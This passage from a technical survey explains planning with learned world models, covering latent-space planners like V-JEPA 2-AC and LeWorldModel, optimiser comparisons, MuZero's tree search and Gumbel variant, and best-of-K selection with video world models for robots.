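| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

Looking one step ahead was enough partly because Assran and colleagues had already divided the hardest task, picking and placing, into stages. They gave the planner images of the object in the gripper, near its destination and in place, and it pursued these goals for four, ten and four steps respectively. They also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well. The results therefore show that the planner can carry out short movements in unfamiliar rooms, but not that it can work out the stages of a task.

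The same team ran the search with Cosmos, a video generator adapted to predict the effects of the robot's actions. Cosmos was so slow that the team tried only 80 candidate action sequences per round. With it, the robot reached target positions 80% of the time but never completed a pick-and-place task. The other model was given ten times as many candidates, so the comparison can't separate the quality of the predictions from the amount of search.

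**LeWorldModel** is far smaller, with 15 million parameters. DINO-WM and V-JEPA 2-AC use frozen encoders pretrained on large collections of images or video, whereas Maes and colleagues trained the encoder and predictor together, using only recordings of each task. This risks collapse, in which every image gets the same latent state. To prevent this, the training loss includes a penalty that pushes the latent states towards a Gaussian distribution with equal spread in every direction.

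On Push-T, a task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into a given position, LeWorldModel succeeded in 96% of trials and DINO-WM in 92%. The difference was two of the 50 test episodes, averaged over three training runs. LeWorldModel also did better on a simulated reaching task, but slightly worse on a task with a 3D cube and worse on the simplest task, moving between two rooms. All the goals were 25 actions away, the length of one plan, so these tests provide little evidence about performance on more distant goals.

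The two models ranked differently when Song and colleagues retrained them and gave them the same planning settings. LeWorldModel succeeded in 59% of trials on Push-T and averaged 28% across five tasks, while DINO-WM succeeded in 66% on Push-T and averaged 62%. Maes co-wrote both papers, which makes a careless re-run less likely. Success rates for these planners evidently depend heavily on the test setup, so only figures from the same experiment are comparable.

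### Which choices matter

The most systematic comparison is *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?* (Terver, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which starts from DINO-WM and varies one part at a time. It compares four optimisers: CEM, plain gradient descent, Adam (a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each number it optimises), and an evolutionary search from the Nevergrad software library.

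CEM did best overall, but the results depended on the task:

- On Meta-World, a set of simulated arm tasks, Adam came first and plain gradient descent was competitive with CEM. The arm could reach these goals by moving steadily closer, so the cost fell smoothly.
- On Push-T and two navigation tasks, both gradient methods did very poorly. The agent sometimes had to move away from the goal first, and gradient descent got stuck. CEM clearly beat the evolutionary search, which settled on precise actions more slowly.
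- On DROID, a dataset of real robot recordings, both sampling methods did much better than the gradient methods. The evolutionary search matched CEM without any tuning, which could make it useful for a new robot.

Euclidean distance beat the sum of absolute differences throughout, although V-JEPA 2-AC uses the latter. For DROID, Terver and colleagues measured how closely the planned actions matched the recorded ones. No robot carried out the planned actions, so these results are not success rates.

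Training the model with readings from the robot's own joints also helped consistently. Without them, the arm in Meta-World came close to the target and then swung back and forth, because the last few millimetres barely changed the image. The model needed at least two recent frames, since a single frame doesn't show how fast anything is moving. Frozen encoders from the DINO family, which learned from still images, did better than V-JEPA's video encoders. The researchers attribute this to DINO separating objects more sharply. Larger models helped on real robot data but not in simulation.

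Training the model on its own predictions prepares it for rollouts but involves a trade-off. Suppose the model makes an error of at most $\delta$ from a correct state, and an existing error grows by a factor of at most $\Lambda$ per step. Terver and colleagues show that after $H$ steps the error is at most

$$\delta\,\frac{\Lambda^H - 1}{\Lambda - 1}$$

for any $\Lambda$ other than 1. At $\Lambda = 1.5$, six steps can turn $\delta$ into almost $21\delta$. At $\Lambda = 1.2$, the limit is about $10\delta$. Practising on longer rollouts should lower $\Lambda$, because the model learns to recover from its own errors, but it may raise $\delta$. In the experiments, two-step practice worked best in simulation and six-step practice on real robot data, where single-step errors are probably larger to begin with.

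The best combination raised success from 64% to 79% on a navigation task with a wall, from 66% to 70% on Push-T, and from 45% to 58% on reaching in Meta-World. These gains are useful, but the planners still often fail on fairly simple tasks.

Two models can make predictions that look alike but differ greatly in how well they plan. While reproducing V-JEPA 2-AC, Terver and colleagues found that a bug in the code behind its published results made part of the training compare a two-step prediction with the wrong frame. Fixing the bug and retraining the model greatly improved its planning on DROID, but the old and new models' predictions looked very similar when turned back into images.

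### Why gradients mislead, and three repairs

Suppose an agent stands opposite its goal with a wall between them and a door off to one side. Every small step towards the door takes it further from the goal, so the gradient points into the wall. CEM may still find a route to the goal if a few of its random candidates happen to go through the door.

Long rollouts also cause a numerical problem, because the planner finds the effect of the first action by multiplying together one set of derivatives per step. Over ten steps, a change that grows by a factor of 1.5 at each step ends up almost 58 times larger, while one that halves at each step shrinks to less than a thousandth of its size. The first action may then get a much larger or much smaller update than the last. This may explain why Maes and colleagues reached 84% on Push-T with Adam but only 26% with plain gradient descent.

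A model that predicts recorded data well can still have misleading gradients, because it isn't trained to guide a search. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) prepares the model for this use by generating additional training data, without changing the planner. Gradient planning then matched or beat CEM on a range of manipulation and navigation tasks in a tenth of the time.

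Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models*, changed the planner. Their method, GRASP, doesn't require the intermediate states to follow from the actions at the start of the search. It treats those states as further numbers to adjust, and penalises any gap between them and the model's predictions. In its simplest form, such a planner minimises

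$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \|f(s_t, a_t) - s_{t+1}\|^2,$$

with $s_0$ fixed at the current state and $s_H$ at the goal.

In the example with the point, the planner could guess that the halfway state is 1.5. The first action then only has to get from 0 to 1.5, and the second from 1.5 to 3. The planner can work on both at once, and no derivative has to pass through the whole rollout. For models that work from images, the derivatives with respect to the state are especially unreliable, so GRASP uses only those with respect to the actions. It also adds randomness to the search. On long-horizon tasks, it succeeded more often than CEM and ordinary gradient descent and found plans faster.

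A third approach reshapes the latent space. Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning*, trained models so that a trajectory follows a nearly straight line through it. If $v_t$ is the direction of movement from one latent state to the next, scaled to length 1, the training loss adds the average of

$$1 - v_t \cdot v_{t+1}.$$

This penalty is zero when two successive movements point the same way and grows as the path bends. Straightening the paths makes gradient descent easier, and the straight-line distance to the goal better reflects how far the agent has to travel. The method consistently improved performance on two-dimensional goal-reaching tasks.

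LeWorldModel's paths became straighter on Push-T during training even without this penalty. *Control-Geometry Straightening for Sampling-Based Latent Planning* (2026) reports that adding the penalty still improved planning, most clearly on the cube and two-room tasks, the two on which LeWorldModel had trailed DINO-WM.

### What latent distance leaves out

Straightening addresses a problem that affects every optimiser. Two latent states can be close together even when the situations they represent differ in the one respect that matters. In *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested how well distances in latent space matched real differences between pairs of images, such as an object's position. On Push-T, the rank correlation was 0.70 for DINO-WM and 0.13 for LeWorldModel. On the cube task, the correlations were 0.46 and zero.

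LeWorldModel's latent states still contained the information, since simple regression models could recover most of the relevant positions from them. But a regression model can amplify a weak signal, while the distance formula weights every direction equally. Hu and colleagues show that a direction's average contribution to the squared distance is twice its variance. If LeWorldModel's training penalty succeeded completely, all 192 directions would have equal variance. The block's position and angle, if they took up three of those directions, would then account for less than 2% of the average squared distance.

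The low correlation on Push-T is hard to reconcile with a 96% success rate. The correlation was calculated on pairs of images from across the dataset, but a planner compares outcomes that all start from the same place, and the distance may be more reliable among those.

Hu and colleagues added a training term that rewards agreement between latent distances and real ones. When they planned with a refined version of CEM, success rates rose by 2.5 to 10.2 percentage points on each of the five tasks. Training the model to make positions easier to recover helped less consistently, which supports their explanation. However, their method needs the true positions of objects during training, which a simulator provides but plain video does not. Someone must also decide in advance which properties matter, and this somewhat limits the choice of goals later.

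The errors do the most harm when an action can't be undone. *The Sense Paradigm for World Models* (2026) compares three common ways of preventing collapse and finds that all of them mix tipped cups with upright ones in latent space. Planning failed more often when the goal was further away. With goals forty steps away, it failed in 38% to 52% of trials on the cup task and in 41% to 76% on a task involving a cliff.

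A better optimiser can't fix failures caused by wrong scoring. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) examines Meta-World cases where CEM failed and an expert's actions were available for comparison. There were 67 such failures with DINO-WM and 85 with a model of the kind Terver and colleagues developed. In every one, CEM had tried a candidate that scored at least as well as the expert's actions, so the predictions or the distance had ranked the plans wrongly.

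## Tree search with a learned model

CEM and gradient descent adjust plans made of numbers. In a board game, or a video game with a few buttons, the agent can list its possible actions, so its possible futures form a tree. The root is the current state, and each branch is an action that leads to a new state. The tree soon grows too large to search in full, since 30 legal moves per turn already give 810,000 sequences of four moves. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) builds only part of the tree, adding one state at a time and using the results so far to decide where to add the next.

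DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero ran MCTS with the exact rules of the game. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) then introduced MuZero, which learns the model it searches with. MuZero receives a list of the legal moves in the current position, but has no rules for the positions after that. It matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), and achieved the best average results at the time across 57 Atari video games.

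### What MuZero learns to predict

MuZero consists of three functions:

- The encoder, $s^0 = h(o_1, \dots, o_t)$, turns the observations so far into a latent state.
- The dynamics function, $r^k, s^k = g(s^{k-1}, a^k)$, takes a latent state and an action and predicts the reward and the next latent state. The superscript counts imagined steps.
- The prediction function, $p^k, v^k = f(s^k)$, gives a probability for each action and an estimate of the state's value.

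MuZero trains the three functions together on recorded play. It encodes a position from the recording and applies the dynamics function to the next five recorded actions. At each step, the predicted reward should match the real reward, and the predicted policy should match the result of the search MuZero ran at that point. The predicted value should match the result of the game or, in Atari, where games are long, the sum of the next ten rewards and a later value estimate. A single loss adds up the errors in all three predictions.

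This loss doesn't require a latent state to match the next observation, so the model can leave out whatever doesn't affect rewards, such as the scenery in a video game. Researchers call a model value-equivalent if it predicts the same values as the real world, whatever its latent states contain. Leaving out details saves capacity but ties the model to one reward. MuZero's model may have discarded details that a new goal depends on, whereas DINO-WM's model can plan towards a new goal picture.

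### How one search works

A search consists of many simulations. MuZero runs 800 per move in board games and 50 per move in Atari. Each simulation follows a path down the tree, adds one state at the end and updates the statistics along the path. For every action $a$ in every state $s$ of the tree, the search keeps a visit count $N(s,a)$, a mean value $Q(s,a)$ and a prior $P(s,a)$, which is the probability that the policy assigns to the action.

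The first stage is selection. Starting at the root, the search repeatedly takes the action with the highest

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}, \qquad c = c_1 + \ln\!\left(1 + \frac{1+N(s)}{c_2}\right).$$

Here $N(s)$ is the total number of visits to the actions in $s$. This formula is the pUCT rule, short for "predictor" and "upper confidence bounds applied to trees". The first term favours actions that have led to good results. The second is an exploration bonus, which is large for actions with a high prior and few visits. Schrittwieser and colleagues set $c_1$ to 1.25 and $c_2$ to 19,652, so $c$ stays close to 1.25 unless a search runs to thousands of simulations.

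Selection ends when the search takes an action it hasn't tried in that state. In the second stage, expansion, the dynamics function predicts the new state and the reward for reaching it, and the prediction function supplies the new state's value and priors. Each simulation therefore needs only one call to each function. These calls often take most of the time, and researchers usually measure a search's budget by the number of simulations, as *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) explains.

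The third stage is backup. For each action on the path, the search adds up the predicted rewards from there to the new state, plus the new state's discounted value. This return $G$ has the same form as the score $J$ of an MPC planner, except that the horizon is the length of the path. The search then updates the action's running average and count:

$$Q \leftarrow \frac{N Q + G}{N + 1}, \qquad N \leftarrow N + 1.$$

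In a two-player game, the value changes sign at each turn because what is good for one player is bad for the other. Atari scores can be any size, so MuZero rescales $Q$ to between 0 and 1 before applying the pUCT rule, with 0 as the lowest value found in the tree so far and 1 as the highest.

### A root with three actions

Suppose MuZero has run ten simulations from a position with three actions, and the rescaled statistics are as follows.

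| Action | Prior | Visits | Mean value | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.84 |
| B | 0.3 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.30 | **0.90** |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

A's bonus, for example, is $0.6 \times \sqrt{10} \times 1.25 / 7 \approx 0.34$. The policy favours A, but B has done better so far and has fewer visits, so the eleventh simulation selects B. If this simulation finds a strong reply by the opponent and returns only 0.20, B's mean value drops to $(3 \times 0.60 + 0.20)/4 = 0.50$, and its bonus shrinks to 0.25 because it now has four visits.

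The scores become 0.86 for A, 0.75 for B and 0.61 for C, so the twelfth simulation selects A. The scores for A and C rose slightly without any new information about either action, because the square root in the bonus grows with every simulation. This growth eventually leads the search to revisit actions with low priors.

After the last simulation, MuZero plays action $a$ with probability proportional to $N(a)^{1/T}$, where $N(a)$ is the action's visit count and $T$ is a temperature. Suppose 50 simulations give actions A, B and C 28, 18 and 4 visits. At $T = 1$, MuZero plays A 56% of the time. At $T = 0.25$, which it uses late in its Atari training, it plays A 85% of the time and almost never plays C. When only the result matters, an agent can take the most-visited action, as the agent in *Finding the Time to Think* (2026) does. The visit count is a safer guide than the mean value because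 an action visited only once can have a high mean by chance.

### Searching with very few simulations

A full-size Go board allows 362 actions, and a search with 16 simulations can try at most 16 of them. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example of how searching so few of the actions can make an agent worse. Three actions have values of 0, 0 and 1, and the policy chooses them with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which earns 0.2 on average. A search with two simulations tries the two most probable actions and takes the better one. It never finds the good action, so it earns nothing.

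Their agent, Gumbel MuZero, chooses partly at random which actions to try. It adds a random number $g(a)$ from a Gumbel distribution to each action's logit, which is the logarithm of its probability up to a constant, and tries the $n$ actions with the highest totals. With this kind of noise, the action with the highest total is an exact random draw from the policy, and the top $n$ are $n$ draws without repeats. After the simulations, the agent takes whichever of these actions has the highest

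$$g(a) + \text{logit}(a) + \sigma(q(a)),$$

where $q(a)$ is the value that the search found and $\sigma$ is an increasing function that sets how much values count.

Without the last term, the choice would be an ordinary draw from the policy. The last term can only change the choice to an action with a higher value, so the agent does at least as well on average as its policy. In the example, the agent tries two actions, and the good action is one of them about 49% of the time. If $\sigma$ gives values enough weight, the agent earns about 0.49 on average.

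When the simulation budget is larger, Gumbel MuZero starts with up to 16 actions and drops the worse half after each round. With 16 actions, a budget of 200 simulations is split into four rounds of 50, so each action gets about three visits in the first round and the two remaining actions get 25 each in the last.

On a 9-by-9 Go board, the original MuZero failed to learn when it trained with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while Gumbel MuZero learned reliably with two. Both used 800 simulations per move when tested, so the result shows that training can work with very little search, but not how well an agent plays with two simulations.

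The guarantee also assumes that the values are correct. *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) points out that when the values are approximate, a better score in the search need not mean a better result in the world. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 textbook, lists variants that address other limits of the original MuZero, including Stochastic MuZero for worlds with chance events and Sampled MuZero for action spaces too large to enumerate. Sampled MuZero draws a few actions from the policy and builds the tree from those. *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026) combines this sampling with Gumbel search and gives reliable value estimates as one condition for improving on the policy.

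### What search adds after training

MuZero searches during both training and testing, so its results alone don't show how much planning at test time contributes. Schrittwieser and colleagues varied how much trained agents searched. In Go, MuZero kept improving up to ten seconds per move, about 100 times as long as its searches in training, and gained as much from the extra time as AlphaZero did with the true rules. In Atari, scores rose slightly up to about 100 simulations and then levelled off. MuZero also played well with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy. The researchers suggest that by the end of training the policy had absorbed the benefits of search.

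Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separated the uses of search more thoroughly. They used eight tasks:

- three maze or video games (Ms. Pac-Man, Hero and a simplified Minipacman)
- two games of strategy (Sokoban and 9-by-9 Go)
- three simulated bodies (a running cheetah, a standing humanoid and Acrobot, a two-part pendulum that the agent must swing upright)

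They trained versions of MuZero that used full search for some purposes and not others. Where a version didn't use search to act, it sampled actions from the policy. Where it didn't use search to produce training targets, it looked only one step ahead. On their scale, an untrained policy scores 0% and the full MuZero scores 100%.

| Training targets from | Actions in training from | Actions in testing from | Median score |
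|---|---|---|---|
| One step of lookahead | Policy | Policy | 46.7% |
| Full search | Policy | Policy | 68.5% |
| One step of lookahead | Full search | Policy | 66.7% |
| Full search | Full search | Policy | 90.3% |
| Full search | Full search | Full search | 100% |

Search during training accounts for 43.6 of the 53.3 points between the first row and the last, and search at test time adds the other 9.7. Search during training helps by giving the policy better targets to learn from and by leading the agent to more useful experience. In a separate test on every task except Go, trained agents scored 7.4 points more with search than without it.

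The results differed greatly between tasks, which these medians don't show. Only Acrobot and Go benefited strongly from search at test time. Sokoban benefited little, although it seems to require planning. This may be because a network trained on Sokoban can learn to plan internally, as Bush and colleagues found in their experiments.

Agents that looked only two steps ahead during training still learned reasonably good policies, including in Sokoban and Go. Hamrick and colleagues found the same pattern of results when they trained the model to reconstruct observations, so the pattern doesn't seem to depend on MuZero's unusual training loss.

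*Muesli* (Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues, 2021) removed the deep search. Its agent learns a model as an additional training task but acts directly from its policy. It matched MuZero's Atari results at about the speed of an agent with no model.

Both studies tested agents on the same tasks they had trained on at length, where a policy should be strongest and planning at test time should add the least. Hamrick and colleagues also note that their environments were mostly deterministic and fully observable, and that each agent learned a single task.

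### Too much search, and the wrong kind

More search at test time can make an agent perform worse. Hamrick and colleagues gave their trained agents up to 625 simulations per move, when most had trained with 50 or fewer. At 625, the median score was 4.7 points lower than with the usual budget. Scores rose slightly on Acrobot and Sokoban but fell on Minipacman.

Errors in the model explain only part of this. When the researchers replaced the learned model with the real simulator, searching with 25, 125 or 625 simulations improved the median score by only about two points. Ms. Pac-Man was an exception. Its score more than doubled, but the simulator contained information that a player can't see, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible, so a realistic model might not achieve this.

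The researchers then replaced MCTS with breadth-first search, which examines every action at one depth before going deeper. Performance fell sharply, even with the real simulator. Sokoban, for example, has five actions, so a breadth-first search with a budget of five tries each action once and takes the one with the highest value. This did much worse than following the policy.

With a perfect model, only the value function can cause the collapse. It was trained on states the agent reached while playing well, so its estimates are least reliable after actions the policy would rarely choose. A search that tries every action will eventually find a bad one whose estimated value is far too high. MCTS is less exposed to these errors because the prior in the pUCT rule keeps most simulations near the policy's choices. LOOP, the planner by Sikchi and colleagues, needed a similar restriction for the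 same reason.

### New mazes and a puzzle

Search with a learned model barely helped Minipacman agents in unfamiliar mazes, although people often expect planning to help most in unfamiliar situations. Hamrick and colleagues trained the agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and then tested them in new ones. Search with the learned model raised the score very slightly up to 125 simulations, after which the score fell sharply. Search with the real simulator helped more, especially for agents that had seen few mazes. But their scores levelled off far below that of an agent trained directly on the new mazes, and began to fall at 3,125 simulations.

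The results led Hamrick and colleagues to ask why an agent needs a model if its policy and value function already work in a new situation. If they don't work there, search won't work well either, because even with a perfect model it needs a good policy or value function to guide it.

Part of the answer may be that generalisation is a matter of degree. A policy and value function can be good enough to guide the search and still make mistakes that the search corrects, as in Go. The puzzle also depends on the task staying the same. If the goal changes, the old policy and value function may no longer help, but planners such as V-JEPA 2-AC need neither.

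### Where MuZero's model is accurate

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) measured how well MuZero's model predicts rewards for different sequences of actions. The researchers trained 20 to 30 agents on each of three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and Breakout, an Atari game in which a paddle bounces a ball at bricks. For the agent's own behaviour, predictions were accurate over one or two steps and got worse over longer horizons. The researchers also compared all possible sequences of four or eight actions from the same states, and found that the model's error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to take.

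On the pole and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training were poor at evaluating the better policies that the same agents learned later. This limits what planning can discover, because a planner can't find a good strategy by searching longer if the model predicts that the strategy will fail.

He and colleagues then searched with and without the policy's guidance. To isolate the model's contribution, they removed the value function and estimated each new state's value from random rollouts in the model. When every action had the same prior, search with the learned model failed completely on the spacecraft task and in Breakout and worked only partly on the pole task. With the policy as the prior, search improved on the policy in the pole and spacecraft tasks, but by much less than it did with the true model. In Breakout it never beat the policy. Besides saving time, the prior therefore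 steers the search towards actions for which the model is accurate.

The complete agents, with their value functions, did substantially better with search than without it throughout training. Since the model alone supported so little improvement, much of this gain may have come from the value function.

Learned models do better in board games. Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, trained small versions of MuZero on five games and added a decoder that turns latent states back into images. In 9-by-9 Go and in Gomoku, where players try to get five stones in a row, the decoded boards were clear for several imagined moves and blurred only gradually. In the Atari games, the decoded images became unreliable beyond five steps, the length of the rollouts in training.

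The effect of more search also differed between board games and Atari games. Go and Gomoku agents kept improving as the number of simulations grew. More search made no difference in Pong, where agents already played almost perfectly. In Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man, performance fell once the search reached thousands of simulations.

Guei and colleagues also explain how a search can succeed with an inaccurate model. MCTS compares averages over many predicted states. In Go, the model overestimated some values and underestimated others, so the average was much more accurate than a single prediction. In Pong, the errors tended to go in the same direction, so averaging didn't reduce them.

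### Games whose rules are given

When a program has the exact rules of a game, only its policy and value function can be wrong, so its results show how much search can add with a perfect model. DeepMind's 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero rated the full program at 5,185 Elo and its network without search at 3,055. A 500-point Elo lead means winning about 95% of games.

Recent chess programs also improve with search. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) explains that a search can find a strong reply to a move that looked promising, or show that a less obvious move leads to a better position. In *Learning to Plan via Supervised Contrastive Learning and Strategic Interpolation* (2025), the rating of a program that keeps only the three best continuations at each step rose from 2,115 Elo at a search depth of two to 2,593 at a depth of six. Increasing the depth from two to three added 203 points,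 while increasing it from five to six added 55.

Search can't make up for a weak network. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) added search to chess policies from five training runs. The search helped consistently, but the resulting programs still won almost no games against Stockfish, a leading chess engine.

A program can also become stronger through more training. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much search extra training can replace in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style agents of different sizes and tested agents on a 9-by-9 board with searches of 1 to 512 positions. Ten times as much computation in training could replace about fifteen times as much in search. An agent with ten times the training computation could therefore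 search about 10 positions per move and match one that searched 150.

Jones was surprised by how much computation at test time was needed to replace computation during training. A search has to find a good move for only one position, while training has to improve play across all of them, so Jones had expected search to need much less. The measurement comes from a small game with simple rules. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes similar gains from training in Connect Four and Pentago, but doesn't test how much search could replace that training.

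In chess, a trained network can play well without tree search. The network presented in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) estimates a value for each legal move and plays the best one. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) report in *Beyond Search-Imitation* that this network reached a rating of 2,895 against people in online blitz games but only 2,299 in a tournament against other programs. They conclude that networks of this kind play at up to human master strength. *PAWN* (2026) gives a rating of 3,692 for Stockfish 18, which combines search with a learned evaluation. The ratings come from different pools, so the gap is only approximate.

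These networks also depend on search indirectly, because they learn by imitating stronger and slower programs. The strongest network that Miłosz and colleagues identify is Chessformer, from the open-source Leela Chess Zero project, which learned to reproduce the visit counts of an MCTS. They trained it further through self-play without search. Its accuracy on chess puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, while its playing strength stayed about the same or improved slightly. A version they trained only on puzzles improved most in puzzle accuracy but lost about 260 Elo in play, so puzzle scores are a poor measure of how well a network plays.

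The correct move was the original Chessformer's second choice in 71% of the puzzles it failed. Even a small search would normally try that move and examine the positions that follow. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) studies a Leela network whose learned preferences override the results of its internal lookahead. When the network searched 2,048 positions, it solved 99.1% of the puzzles that the paper classes as "forgotten".

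## Ranking a policy's proposals by their imagined outcomes

A large robot policy usually generates its actions by random sampling, so it can propose a different movement each time it runs on the same camera images. A planner can sample $K$ candidates from the policy instead of searching for actions itself. It predicts the outcome of each candidate with a world model, scores the predictions, executes the candidate with the best score, and starts again from the new observation. Researchers call this best-of-$K$ or best-of-$N$ selection. Each candidate is usually an action chunk, a short sequence of movements that the robot carries out before it plans again.

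Unlike CEM, best-of-$K$ stops after one round of sampling, so it can only choose among the policy's proposals. This limits how much it can improve on the policy, but it keeps the planner near behaviour that the world model has seen in training, much as MuZero's policy prior does. Best-of-$K$ also needs few predictions, which matters when a slow video generator produces each one.

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Visual Quality*, set out three conditions for selection to help:

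- The candidates must lead to different outcomes. If every proposed grasp would miss the cup, or every one would succeed, it doesn't matter which the planner picks.
- The predictions must show the difference. A model that has only seen successful grasps may predict a cup in the gripper whatever the robot does.
- The score must put the better outcome first.

Most planners use one of three kinds of score. A learned value function can score the predicted state directly, but it needs training data that includes failures. The distance to a goal image needs no such data, but requires someone to supply the image. A vision-language model can compare predicted images with a written instruction and needs no training on the task, though it may miss that a gripper is a few millimetres out of place.

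### Generative Predictive Control

In *Inference-Time Enhancement of Generative Robot Policies via Predictive World Modeling*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2025) added a world model to a policy they had trained on demonstrations and then frozen. They call the method Generative Predictive Control. The world model generates future camera images one step at a time, and a small network estimates the reward from them. One version ranks the policy's proposals by predicted reward. Another improves a single proposal by following the gradient of the reward through the world model. The two can be combined.

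On Push-T from camera images, the researchers measured how much the block overlapped its target, where 1 is a perfect match:

| Method | Overlap | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 0.642 | 0.5 |
| Rank 50 candidates | 0.698 | 5.8 |
| Rank 100 candidates | 0.739 | 11.7 |
| Refine one candidate with 25 gradient steps | 0.791 | 39.1 |
| Refine ten candidates, then rank them | 0.882 | 374.1 |

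Refining one candidate worked better than choosing among 100, so the policy's proposals were limiting the planner. But the best result took more than six minutes per decision, which is possible only because the simulator pauses while the planner runs.

In an easier version, the planner received the block's position directly. Ranking 1,000 candidates raised the overlap from 0.812 to 0.932, and ranking 5,000 added almost nothing. Planning with the real simulator instead of the learned model reached 0.952, so the model's errors reduced the overlap only slightly.

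Planning without the policy's proposals failed, with CEM, MPPI and plain gradient ascent all staying below 0.2 on the camera version. Qi and colleagues also found that adding recordings of random movements to the world model's training demonstrations improved performance by about 10%. Ranking depends on telling bad actions from good ones, and a model trained only on expert demonstrations has little basis for predicting what a bad action does.

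### Cosmos Policy's planning mode

*Cosmos Policy* (2026) describes a robot policy that researchers at NVIDIA and Stanford built from a video generator with two billion parameters. This world-action model uses one network to generate an action chunk, images of the scene after the chunk, and an estimate of that scene's value. The robot ordinarily executes the chunk and ignores the other outputs. Many world-action models likewise generate one future without comparing it with others.

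In planning mode, the policy proposes eight action chunks. For each, the model predicts the future three times and estimates the value of each prediction five times. The planner checks whether most of these 15 estimates indicate success or failure, then averages only the estimates in the majority so that a few outliers don't distort the result. The robot then executes the entire best chunk, which lasts two seconds.

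The researchers found that a model trained only on demonstrations was not good enough for planning. For example, it failed to predict that the gripper would lose its hold on the slider of a plastic bag. They therefore fine-tuned a copy on 648 recorded attempts, including failures. The original model proposes the actions, and the fine-tuned copy predicts and scores their outcomes.

They tested planning on two tasks with a real two-armed robot: collecting candies in a bowl and putting a candy in a ziploc bag. From difficult starting positions, planning raised the average score by 12.5 points on a 100-point scale that measures how much of the task the robot completes. They also trained a version that estimates the value of an action directly, without predicting its outcome. This version did worse with the same data, which is evidence that predicting outcomes helped.

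The test may overstate the planner's performance, though. Of the 648 attempts, 505 came from the team's earlier evaluation, in which five policies had 101 trials each, so the refined model had probably seen outcomes from starting positions much like those in the planning test. The search was also slow. It took 4.9 seconds on eight high-end graphics processors to choose two seconds of movement.

### World-in-World

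Most tests of video models evaluate only the generated video. *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 160 benchmarks for robots and world models and finds only four that turn predictions into executed actions. One of the four is *World-In-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR.

The benchmark puts different world models into the same loop. A proposal policy suggests several plans, and an interface translates each into the input the model accepts, such as a text prompt, a camera path or a list of low-level actions. The model predicts what the agent would see, and a second policy chooses a plan or revises the decision. The agent acts, observes the result and repeats the process. The benchmark measures whether the agent completes the task.

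| Task | Test size | No world model | Best world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify a partly hidden object, moving for a better view | 551 episodes | 50.3% | 64.8% |
| Find the spot where a photograph was taken | 144 episodes | 35.4% | 46.5% |
| Explore a building and answer a question about it | 184 questions | 45.7 points | 48.6 points |
| Control a robot arm, with proposals from a vision-language model | 200 episodes | 44.5% | 46.5% |
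| Control a robot arm, with proposals from a diffusion policy | 200 episodes | 24.0% | 44.7% |

The last column shows the best of several models on each task, so it overstates what someone who picked a model in advance could expect. Still, on the first two tasks, the vision-language policy did better with every world model it was tested with than it did alone.

The robot-arm results are harder to interpret. When a vision-language model made the proposals, video generators without extra training did not improve results, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that current models struggle with contact and precise motion. Yet the weaker diffusion policy nearly doubled its success rate with a fine-tuned world model. Its proposals may have varied more in quality, so that choosing among them helped more.

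More computation also helped. When the average number of predictions per episode rose from 3 to 11, success at identifying objects rose from 53.4% to 61.0% with one fine-tuned video model and from 56.6% to 62.6% with a larger model. Better ranking may account for only part of the gain, because the agent in this task also uses the predicted views as evidence about what the object is.

The best-known finding is that controllability matters more than visual quality. Zhang and colleagues measured controllability by how closely the predicted images matched the real ones after the same actions, and visual quality with networks trained to predict which images people prefer. Success correlated more strongly with controllability than with visual quality. When they fine-tuned the video generator Wan2.1 on recordings of actions and the resulting views, success rose from 58.3% to 62.6% at identifying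 objects and from 38.2% to 45.1% at finding the photographed spot.

This fits the condition that predictions must show the difference between candidates. If a model follows instructions only loosely, "turn left" and "turn right" may produce equally good-looking videos of the same corridor. Runway Gen4 is an exception to the pattern. This commercial generator was controlled with text prompts and not fine-tuned, yet it had the best result at identifying objects.

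A model can also learn this sensitivity more directly. *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) describes a training method that compares the action an agent took with alternatives. Adding the method to LeWorldModel improved planning in every environment tested.

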